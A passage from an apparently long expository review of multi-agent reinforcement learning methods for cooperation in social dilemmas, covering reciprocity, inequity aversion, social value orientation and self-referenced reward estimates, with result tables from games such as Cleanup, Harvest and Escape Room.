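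The table compares strategies in the circular game, in points per 100 steps. Safety and incentive mean the same as they do for amTFT, except that there are now three other players, who either all use the strategy in question or all defect.

| Circular Collect | Group total | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −1.0 | −15.5 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −1.2 | −18.0 |
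| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | −0.4 | 18.8 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −15.2 | −17.8 |

With two separate pairs, ordinary tit-for-tat scores 64.1 and the graph-based version 67.1, so the graph matters mainly when help can't go straight back.

These advantages depend on knowing who is cooperating. When the agents had to detect cooperation themselves in the circular game, the group's total was still 57.9, but safety fell to −14.1 and the incentive to −16.0. A defector could exploit them almost as easily as it could exploit unconditional cooperators. Detection also requires each agent to see the whole state and everyone's actions.

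The method also needs a lot of training in advance. Each agent learns a separate policy for every combination of others it might help, and trains each policy on those agents' rewards. If it always includes its own reward too, it needs eight policies in a group of four and 512 in a group of ten.

A graph also does not always let agents punish only the defector. If one of the four agents defects and the others can form a smaller loop, they can keep cooperating without it. A pure circle contains no smaller loop, so if D stops helping A, A can respond only by stopping its help to B, and the punishment reaches D only after B and C have suffered from it.

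### A prior over what the partner values

The two methods above compare actions. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, instead have an agent infer what the others value. (*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of their desires and beliefs.) Their *Bayesian Reciprocator* maximises

U_i = R_i + Σ_j B_ij R_j,

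where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of player j, and B_ij is the probability it assigns to j having the same kind of utility function. With one partner, a belief of 0 is equivalent to a prosociality weight of 0, a belief of 0.5 to a weight of one third, and certainty to a weight of 0.5. The social preference therefore changes with the evidence, and the prior is a literal probability distribution. At the start, the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types it might meet.

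In one game, a player can keep a point or give it up so that the other player gets 3. A Reciprocator gives if it believes the chance that the other player is also a Reciprocator is above one third. Suppose that Bob is a Reciprocator, that Alice may be a Reciprocator, selfish or an unconditional altruist, and that players choose at random 2.5 percent of the time. If Alice moves first and keeps her point, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls from 50 to about 2 percent, so he keeps his point too. If she gives up her point, his belief rises to 66 percent, so he gives his up.

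If Bob moved first and kept his point by mistake, a Reciprocator in Alice's place would conclude that he was selfish and refuse to give. When Alice refuses, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 66 percent, because her refusal rules out little except that she is an altruist. Bob can thus distinguish justified punishment from selfishness.

To do this, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end this regress by assuming that players who have seen the same events draw the same conclusions from them. The agent keeps one set of beliefs for each group of players who have observed the same interactions. The number of sets grows linearly with the number of players if all interactions are private or all are public, but in the worst case it reaches 2^n for n players.

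Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent on randomly generated games for two or three players. In each game, one player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit another, and the options and payoffs were different every time. Tit-for-tat can't play these games because no action is labelled "cooperate". In a simulated population of ten, players tended to copy the types that earned the most. When pairs met privately, selfish players won if each pair played fewer than three games, and Reciprocators became the most common type from three games on. With nine games per pair, Reciprocators withstood error rates of up to 30 percent.

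The same agent also cooperated when each pair met only once, if enough others could watch. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help those who have helped others. The agent was much more sensitive here to errors in what players saw. Selfish players took over once 7.5 percent of observations were wrong, because players then held different beliefs but assumed they agreed.

When Reciprocators competed with tit-for-tat and several other well-known strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. Their cooperative rivals broke down when the error rate exceeded 10 percent, while Reciprocators stayed ahead at error rates of 20 to 30 percent.

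The agent must be given everyone's payoffs in advance, since it can't otherwise tell whether an action was generous. It also starts with a list of possible types, and in these experiments the list contained exactly the types in the population. If a partner valued others in a way that wasn't on the list, the agent would have to choose the closest listed type, which would be wrong. A correct inference can also lead the agent to exploit its partner, because it puts no weight on the partner's payoff once it is sure that the partner is an unconditional altruist.

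The generated games also make it easy to direct cooperation at particular players, because each gift goes to one chosen player. In the Zurich game, by the same formula, a Reciprocator contributes if its beliefs about the other three add up to more than 1.5. Three Reciprocators who trust each other would therefore go on contributing next to a known free rider. If they invested all their tokens, they would end with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

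Cooperation may not require inferring what others value. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes evolutionary simulations in which populations cooperated and resisted defectors simply because individuals adjusted their behaviour to each partner separately.

### Learning to manage a reputation

Reputation gives agents in a large group another way to decide whom to help, but it makes it harder for a learning agent to work out which of its actions led to a reward. Helping one agent changes what that agent tells others, which changes how they act, and the benefit may come much later from a different agent. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, study a game in which a donor gives up some reward to benefit a recipient, who then rates the donor. Their agent learns a model of how each of the others donates and rates, then uses these models to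 calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later rewards.

In a group of three, the agent earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have earned, while standard learning methods settled on giving almost nothing. When each pair met only once in each role, so that helping could be rewarded only through reputation, the agent earned only 79 percent of the full-cooperation amount and rated everyone the same. In populations of 5 to 30, it earned 93 to 95 percent of the reference score against opponents that followed a fixed reputation rule.

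Each of these groups had only one learner, which joined a population whose rules were already in place. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which all the agents had public reputations and learned by trial and error. In that work, cooperation did not arise until the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

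## What happens when groups of agents dislike inequality or value others' rewards?

An agent that reciprocates in a group has to work out who cooperated. A social preference avoids this problem because it is part of the agent's reward from the start of training and depends only on what the agents earn. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents, which have this kind of preference, did well in Stag Hunts, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Cleanup and Harvest are harder because agents gain by letting others do the work or show restraint, and the damage appears much later.

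### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion compares payoffs. This is easy in a matrix game, where all players receive their payoffs together. In Cleanup, two agents may eat equally many apples in an episode but seldom at the same step, so an agent that compared rewards step by step would find inequality whenever anybody ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a *smoothed reward* e for each agent, in which old rewards gradually fade:

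e_i(t) = γλ e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here r_i(t) is the reward agent i gets from the game at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. In a group of N, the agent learns from

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0),

where both sums run over the other agents j. As in the original model, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. The agents can see everybody's smoothed reward. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, and mostly studied the two dislikes separately.

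For example, suppose there are two agents and γλ is 0.9. Agent A eats an apple at each of the first three steps while agent B cleans the river.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's reward from the game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A's smoothed reward | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| B's smoothed reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's penalty if β = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
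| B's penalty if α = 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

A's penalty is small at each step, but it continues after A stops eating. As long as A stays ahead, each apple adds 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 points to its total penalty, half of what the apple is worth. If γλ were 0.97, the total would be 1.67 points, so A would do better to leave the apple.

B's penalty gives it a reason to punish A. In this version of both games, an agent can fine another with a beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from its target. If B fines A at step 4, A's smoothed reward falls to −47.6, so B is no longer behind and ends the step with −1 instead of −12.2.

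Hughes and colleagues checked that these penalties produce the behaviour seen in dictator games. They put two agents in separate rooms with apples and gave one of them a button that a selfish learner had no reason to press. Agents that disliked being ahead often pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other room, which could only reduce their own harvest. Agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained none.

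### An early warning

An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gains at once and loses much later, so it struggles to connect the loss to what it did. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion provides a warning before the patch dies. If the agent dislikes being ahead, it incurs a penalty as soon as it gets ahead of the others. If the others dislike being behind, they become worse off at the same moment, which gives them a reason to fine it.

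They support the argument with a simple model of a large group. In the short run, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a share q of the group cooperates, a defector that dislikes being ahead loses βq(d − c), so cooperating gives the higher short-run reward when βq is above 1. No β below 1 can meet this condition in a single comparison, but smoothing counts each apple over many steps, so a small β can have the effect of a large one. The condition also requires enough cooperators, because a defector surrounded by defectors isn't ahead of anybody. According to Hughes and colleagues, early training produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to overharvest.

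A further experiment tested whether timing matters by delaying the penalties. The benefit of disliking inequality disappeared in Cleanup, and agents no longer policed overharvesting effectively in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by changing the long-run reward for cooperating, a delay should have mattered much less. But a delay makes any reward harder to learn from, so the experiment shows only that the signal has to be prompt. Another prompt signal, such as a small reward for cleaning, might have worked equally well.

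### Cleaning in one game and fines in the other

Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents that all disliked being ahead achieved a high collective return, with two of the agents regularly cleaning large amounts of waste. Cleaning quickly narrows an agent's lead because it makes apples grow for the others. Disliking being behind did not help in this game, because a fine lowers a free rider's reward without making cleaning more attractive.

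In Harvest, the dislike of being ahead brought only a small improvement. Which agent is ahead depends on where the apples are and changes quickly, so the penalty for being ahead is a noisy guide to sustainable behaviour. The dislike of being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to take less.

Each fine takes 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The agents ate many more apples than selfish learners, but lost a large part of that gain to fines. Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also spend much of what they gain from cooperation on punishment.

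The solution in Cleanup loses no reward to fines but works only if most of the group dislikes being ahead. An agent without this dislike can stay in the field and eat while the others clean. Disliking being ahead gives the cleaners no reason to stop cleaning, since they are not ahead of that agent. Hughes and colleagues call agents with this preference "quite exploitable". They also point out that their agents judge by outcomes instead of predictions, which is a problem in games with a lot of luck, as it was for CCC in the risky version of Pong. The designer must also decide how many agents get each preference, which is especially difficult if the players have different roles.

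Stronger penalties for inequality can make outcomes worse. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a strong dislike of being ahead and let them see everyone's true rewards, the agents stopped eating apples in Cleanup.

### A target for the division of rewards

Inequity aversion always pulls towards equality. The agents of McKee and colleagues, whose social value orientation (SVO) is a target for the division of rewards, can also prefer to be behind:

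θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w × |SVO − θ|

They smooth the rewards in θ over time, as Hughes and colleagues do. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 2 and the others' average is 6. Then θ is arctan(6/2), or about 72°, which is about 3° from the target of an agent with an SVO of 75° and 27° from the target of one with an SVO of 45°.

The angle would be the same with 20 and 60, because it depends only on the ratio. With a target of 45°, the social part of the utility therefore has the same value whether everyone has 6 points or everyone has 60. At 90°, a weighted sum gives no weight to the agent's own reward, whereas McKee and colleagues' formula still counts that reward in full and subtracts a penalty for any deviation from the target.

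They trained populations of 30 agents, in groups of five, on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same SVO, and in the mixed ones its standard deviation was between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows the average collective return and a measure of equality, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

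| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
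| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

With an average target of 45°, the agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup, whether or not they were alike. This is probably because a 45° target requires only an equal division, and agents that all earn almost nothing are close to equal. At 90°, an agent reaches its target only if others earn something, so it has a reason to clean.

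### The lazy agent problem

The identical altruists had the highest return in HarvestPatch and a fairly high one in Cleanup, but a few agents received most of it. In HarvestPatch their equality score was by far the lowest of any population. Each agent preferred the others to earn more than it did, which is impossible for all of them at once. Most gave up their own harvest to support the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples, against their own preference.

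McKee and colleagues describe this as a variant of the *lazy agent problem*. The name comes from teams with a shared reward, in which one agent may learn to do nothing because its teammates earn the reward for it. Here, an agent neglects collecting apples and gets its utility from the others' success.

Such agents also play the same role whichever agents they meet, even though the mix of roles changes from one episode to the next. For example, if 6 of the 30 agents ate and the other 24 only cleaned, about 30 percent of randomly drawn groups of five would contain no eater, so nobody in those groups would collect the apples.

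Other methods that reward agents for the group's success have produced similar divisions of labour. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents learned to play Cleanup using the collective reward, and one came to monopolise the apples while another mainly cleaned. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents that each added the others' average reward to their own. The group collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

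The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided most of this inequality. To see what these agents did, McKee and colleagues picked one successful population in each game and recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with a higher SVO removed more waste and tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch and kept further away from other agents, which prevented several agents from emptying the same patch. Small differences in SVO seem to have determined which agents did more of the work, without confining any agent to a single role.

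The results are weaker evidence for diversity itself. McKee and colleagues did not train a population in which every agent had an SVO of 75°, so the high return in Cleanup could be due to the average SVO rather than the variation around it. At an average of 45°, where they had both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference to the return. Among the mixed populations with a high average SVO, more variation was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch, but there was no significant effect in Cleanup.

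Their overall comparison of mixed and identical populations has a similar problem. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in identical ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But a third of the identical populations were completely selfish, while even the least generous mixed populations had an average SVO of 15°.

### Agents that earn different amounts

All the agents so far earn the same reward per apple, so a difference in rewards usually means they behaved differently. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and the other five earn 1.5. Two agents that behave identically can then earn unequal amounts, and an inequity-averse agent treats this like any other inequality.

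With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With SVO, the low earners attacked the high earners with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. Both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting them to narrow the gap in rewards.

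They therefore compare each agent with its own record. If an agent's smoothed reward has so far ranged from e_min to e_max, they replace the current value e with

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min).

An agent that earns 0.5 per apple and one that earns 1.5 now both score 1 when they match their own best past performance. This change and two others, one of which sets the strength of the preference separately for each type of agent, together made both types more cooperative and removed the difference in how often others hit them.

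Normalising also keeps rewards from going below zero, where the SVO angle becomes ambiguous. An agent with a reward of 1 whose partners average −3 has the same angle as an agent with −1 whose partners average 3, although the first benefits at the others' expense and the second is altruistic. Negative rewards are common in games where a fine takes away 50 points.

However, measuring agents against their own past can hide inequality. An agent that others have always exploited has a low personal best, so it may score 1 while earning much less than they do.

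### Altruism and fairness in one utility function

Altruists in Cleanup do the work but divide the gains badly, while agents that care only about equality may share very little. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine the two motives. They use a function that economists call a *constant elasticity of substitution* utility. For two players, with x as the agent's own return and y as its partner's, it is

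u = [(1 − s)x^ρ + s y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The prosociality weight s sets how much the agent cares about its partner, and ρ sets how much it minds inequality. At ρ = 1, the utility is an ordinary weighted sum of the two returns, so the agent ignores inequality. (The paper's text gives this value as 0, but by its formula it is 1.) As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the utility approaches the smaller of the two returns, so the agent cares only about whoever has less.

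The table compares the weighted sum for different ways of dividing ten apples, using the values Wei and colleagues chose for Cleanup (s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2).

| Own apples, partner's apples | 10, 0 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (s = 0.7, ρ = 1) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Combined utility (s = 0.7, ρ = 0.2) | 0.02 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

With the weighted sum, the agent prefers its partner to get everything, which is how altruists end up in fixed roles. With the combined utility, it would still be generous, giving its partner about 7.4 apples and keeping 2.6, but it has a reason to make sure both eat.

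Wei and colleagues also apply the utility to future returns, whereas inequity-averse agents compare what each agent has earned so far. An agent that has just cleaned the river has few recent rewards and appears to be behind, even if it is about to eat the apples its work makes possible. Comparing future returns takes those apples into account.

They tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. The table shows the average points per 1,000-step episode.

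| Cleanup, two agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 310 | 0.77 |
| Shared reward | 0 | 180 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Selfish | 0 | 120 | 0.34 |

The pairs with a shared reward cleaned almost as much as those with the combined utility, but one agent always did all the cleaning. When both agents cleaned, each use of the beam brought in about 1.03 points, compared with 0.64 when only one did. Inequity-averse pairs reached a roughly equal division mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner, and they did little extra cleaning.

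Wei and colleagues then changed the two settings one at a time in Cleanup. Raising s, which makes agents more altruistic, led to more cleaning and divided the work more evenly, but at the highest values one agent again did most of the cleaning and equality collapsed. Lowering ρ, which gives fairness more weight, hardly changed the amount of cleaning but made both the work and the rewards more equal.

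In Harvest, concern for fairness had much less effect. Two agents with the combined utility earned 720 points per episode, compared with 580 for a shared reward, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones. But rewards were fairly equal under every method, so there was little inequality to correct. In groups of five, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even at −10 the agents depleted the apples to some extent.

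These comparisons don't show how well the method works in larger groups. Even the selfish pairs always had one cleaner, because a lone cleaner in a pair can eat a good part of what it grows. An agent has less reason to clean in a group of five, where selfish learners usually fail completely. The Harvest comparison also used only one random seed per method.

Wei and colleagues add that their agents tend not to punish free riders. They also mention noise, which Peysakhovich and Lerer raised as a problem with adding a partner's reward to one's own.

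### Caring about only part of the group

In all these experiments, agents care about the whole group. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, place 5 to 20 agents on a social network and let each agent care only about some of its neighbours. An agent's reward in training is its own reward plus the sum of the rewards of those it cares about. They compare three versions:

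- Agents care about all their direct neighbours.
- Agents care only about neighbours with whom they form a triangle, in which all three know each other.
- Agents care only about neighbours who lie on the shortest path to the most central agent, meaning the one that most often connects others.

Agents with more neighbours are more altruistic because each neighbour's reward is added to their own. On a star network where everyone cares about direct neighbours, the central agent adds the rewards of four others to its own, which is equivalent to a prosociality weight of 0.8. Each outer agent adds only the centre's reward, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.5.

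In Cleanup, the agent with the most neighbours usually became the main cleaner and earned the least. On the star network, the central agent only cleaned in all five runs. When agents cared only about triangles, the members of each triangle divided into cleaners and eaters, while agents outside the triangles ate and never cleaned. In the third version, the most central agents almost never cleaned, because so many others cared about their rewards and cleaned for them.

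Who an agent cares about therefore helps determine who does the work. An agent that nobody else cares about can still benefit, because anyone can take the apples that cleaners grow. In groups of this kind, an agent that cares about others gets less reward if they don't care back. Gao and Ventresca found the same pattern in Harvest, where agents outside the triangles fired more often and took more apples than those inside.

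Some agents in Harvest also used fines to protect those they cared about. When agents cared about their direct neighbours, the best-connected ones generally fired the most and harvested the least. Within triangles, one member typically fired about three times as often as the others. Gao and Ventresca interpret the firing as costly punishment of agents that deplete the field, although they infer this motive from who fired and who lost reward.

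On the star network, the central agent learned to punish in only two of the five runs. In the other three it rarely punished, and the outer agents, which had no ties to each other, fined one another indiscriminately as they competed for apples. The group's collective return in these runs was lower than on any other network.

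## What if an agent cannot see what others gain?

Most of the agents with social preferences described so far read the others' rewards directly. A prosocial agent adds its partner's reward to its own, and Hughes and colleagues let their inequity-averse agents observe every player's smoothed reward at each step. A simulator already computes these rewards, so researchers can pass them to every agent, but they are rarely available outside a simulator. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. People can't read each other's rewards either. They see what happens to someone and imagine themselves in that position.

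### Rewards on different scales

Even if every agent reported its reward, the numbers might not be comparable. If a designer multiplies all of a selfish agent's rewards by ten, the agent's best policy stays the same, but a prosocial partner will treat that agent very differently. Suppose A earns 1 point per apple and B earns 10. An agent that maximises the sum of their rewards would give up nine of A's apples to get B one more, although the tenfold difference may reflect only the designer's choice of units.

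Comparing rewards can also mislead an agent. Demir and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence they receive. If the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. The second has exploited the first and achieved their best possible result, but an inequity-averse agent in that position would see itself as worse off because its sentence is longer.

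Demir and colleagues address this by measuring each agent's outcome against its own range from worst to best, as they also do in Harvest. Each prisoner then scores 1 for exploiting the other, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. This assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to both prisoners, which we can't tell from their prison sentences alone.

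They also relax the requirement that every agent sees everyone's rewards. An agent gets up-to-date values only from agents it can see, which also pass on their latest information about the rest. The agents still have to report truthfully how well they are doing.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues withhold the others' rewards altogether. During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the agents, but only its own reward. It learns a model f of its own reward and applies it to what happens to the others:

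estimated reward of agent j = f(o, a, o′),

where o is what agent j observed, a is the action it took, and o′ is what it observed next. For example, an agent that has eaten apples learns that doing so is worth 1 point. When another agent eats an apple, it estimates that the other has gained 1 point. Mohamed and colleagues call preferences based on such estimates *self-referenced*. They put everyone's outcomes on one scale, the observer's own.

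The model can transfer from one agent to another because each observation shows the game from its agent's position. The model also needs examples of rewards, but an agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples and could forget what they are worth. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them.

The agent smooths these estimates over time, as Hughes and colleagues do with true rewards. It can also add a *look-ahead*, which uses its own value function to estimate the future reward from the other agent's position. An agent that has just cleaned the river then gets credit for the apples about to grow.

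There are two ways to use the result. In *Self-Referenced Reward*, the agent adds a social preference, such as inequity aversion, to its reward. *Self-Referenced Advantage* leaves the reward alone and changes how strongly the agent reinforces each action. In an ordinary policy gradient, that strength depends on how much better things went for the agent than its value function predicted. Here the agent calculates a similar score for each of the others, using its own reward model and value function. For a purely benevolent agent, which cares about the others' average outcome, the strength becomes

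own score + α × (average score of the others),

where α is the weight on the others. If the agent strips a patch of apples and the others' prospects get worse, the action loses some of its credit even though the agent gained from it.

Inequity aversion works poorly in this second form. Being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores. It never reduces the agent's reward, so the agent has little reason to stop being ahead.

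### Escape Room and Nash welfare

One of the three test games is *Escape Room*, which *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced to study agents that reward one another for cooperating. In Mohamed and colleagues' version with five agents, each agent can stay where it is, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever costs 1 point. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10 points. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, when three agents pull the lever and the other two go to the door. Selfish learners earn about 0, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents.

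A total of 17 doesn't show whether the agents take turns or the same three pay every time. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean of the agents' returns, which they calculate as

W = exp[(1/N) Σ log(1 + R_i)] − 1.

R_i is agent i's return, averaged over many episodes, and N is the number of agents. In Escape Room, where returns can be negative, they first add 5 to each return. If five agents earn 300 points each, W is 300. If one earns nothing and the others earn 375 each, the total is the same but W falls to about 114.

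Inequity-averse agents reached the full 17 points with either self-referenced or true rewards, with or without the look-ahead. Benevolent agents that used estimates in their reward earned nothing without the look-ahead, because agents that have never been through the door have no reward to recognise in others. But in the groups that reached 17 points, the same three agents lost a point in every episode. Nash welfare in these groups was therefore 7.0, compared with 8.4 if everyone had earned an equal share.

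To spread the burden more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes. An agent that had been ahead then gave less weight to its own gains. The poorest agent gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell to 13.1.

The total fell because the agents could not agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever in the first step about 35 percent of the time. Exactly three pulled it in 18 percent of episodes, the rate expected if they chose independently. In a related test with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with one shared record of true returns made little difference, so poor estimates were not the main problem.

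### Output and fair shares in Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, the benevolent agents with true rewards from the previous section produced the most but shared it least equally. The two poorest agents in the group did 96 percent of the cleaning. The table compares this group with other groups of five.

| Cleanup | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 37 |
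| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

When benevolent agents' rewards used estimates of what others gained instead of the true values, the agents produced almost as much and divided it just as unfairly. Hiding others' rewards therefore does not by itself make agents fairer.

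The inequity-averse agents in the last row shared both the work and the apples. Their two poorest members did 51 percent of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40 percent. The group collected 177 fewer apples (about 12 percent) than the most productive group, but its poorest agent earned 252 instead of nothing.

They also did better than inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but this is weak evidence that estimates are better than true rewards, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead in this comparison. The look-ahead roughly doubled their output. It corrects an error caused by smoothing rewards, which makes an agent that is cleaning look far behind, much as Wei and colleagues do by comparing future returns. This error is probably why agents with true rewards and a strong dislike of being ahead stopped eating. The result also depends on group size. With three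 agents, inequity aversion produced 820 apples with true rewards and 664 with estimates and the look-ahead. With seven agents, it produced 345 and 1,006 respectively.

Output in Harvest was highest when benevolent agents had true rewards. In groups of seven, these agents earned 657 points, compared with 416 for benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update and 211 for selfish learners. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benevolent groups partly to poor estimates. The reward model in this game relied on image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point fine for being hit by a beam dominated what the model learned.

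However, most of the additional output went to one agent, which took about 560 of the 657 points. Nash welfare was 6 in this group, 36 with estimates and 30 for selfish learners. It was highest, at 42, for agents that ignored the others and only rescaled their own reward, so a high Nash welfare is not evidence that agents care about each other.

### When agents see only part of the map

In these experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only a 15-by-15 window around them. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup. The inequity-averse agents that had shared well before now collected nothing, or about 400 apples if they had a memory.

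Their reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused much of the problem. It applied an agent's value function to a window showing a different part of the map, which the agent had not learned to value from that position, and this produced false gaps between agents. Adding the look-ahead to inequity-averse agents with true rewards reduced their output from 573 apples to none. Removing it from the agents with estimates raised their output to only 111 apples, so it may not be the only cause.

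Even with the smaller window, each agent received the others' observations during training, which it could not have obtained by watching them from across the map. The method removes the need to share rewards, but outside a simulator, agents would still have to share their observations or reconstruct one another's.

### Projecting one's own values onto others

An agent can use self-reference to recover another agent's reward only if both value the same events equally. To test what happens when they don't, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. The other three agents, which get 1 point per apple, then underestimate what these two gain, and these two overestimate what the other three gain.

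The estimates remained useful. Among inequity-averse agents, the poorest earned 224 points using estimates of others' rewards and 117 using the true rewards. Among benevolent agents, the poorest earned 101 points using estimates and 1 using the true rewards. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice the reward.

Whether this is fair depends on what should be equal. These two agents would have to eat fewer apples to equalise rewards, but to maximise the total reward they would have to eat more and leave the cleaning to the others. Agents with true rewards had the information to do either, but they also failed to divide the apples by value.

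The test therefore doesn't show that projecting one's own values is harmless. Self-referenced agents lost nothing by ignoring a difference that the better-informed agents didn't act on either. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a real test would need a preference that responds to the difference when agents can see it, such as a strong dislike of being ahead. They also cite research showing that people tend to assume others share their preferences.

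The test was also mild because every agent still liked apples. If one agent ate only apples and another only pears, a model of the first agent's reward would show no gain when the second ate a pear. A benevolent agent might then clear away the pears to make room for apples.

### Other ways to do without the others' rewards

Morri and colleagues also use an agent's own experience to judge its partner's position. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action, swaps the two actions in its own value function, and adds the result to the value it expects for itself. The method requires both players to have the same actions and rank the outcomes the same way, but their payoffs can differ in size. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs, two such agents learned to cooperate.

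But an agent that estimates its partner's gains can still be exploited. Against a selfish PPO learner in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the purely cooperative version earned 0.7 points and its partner 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a second policy for lowering the partner's estimated value, and a rule for switching to it when the partner's actions are worse for the agent than expected. With this rule, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points.

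*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives agents a bonus for influencing what others do, so they need to see only others' actions and don't have to estimate their rewards. These agents achieved higher collective rewards in Cleanup and Harvest than the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. But influence does not measure how well others are doing.

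A CCC agent needs even less information during play, because it judges its partner by the reward the agent itself receives. It can tell whether it is getting what it would expect from a cooperative partner, but not whether its partner is getting anything. Peysakhovich and Lerer also train the agent's cooperative policy on both players' rewards, so it can do without seeing its partner's rewards only after training.

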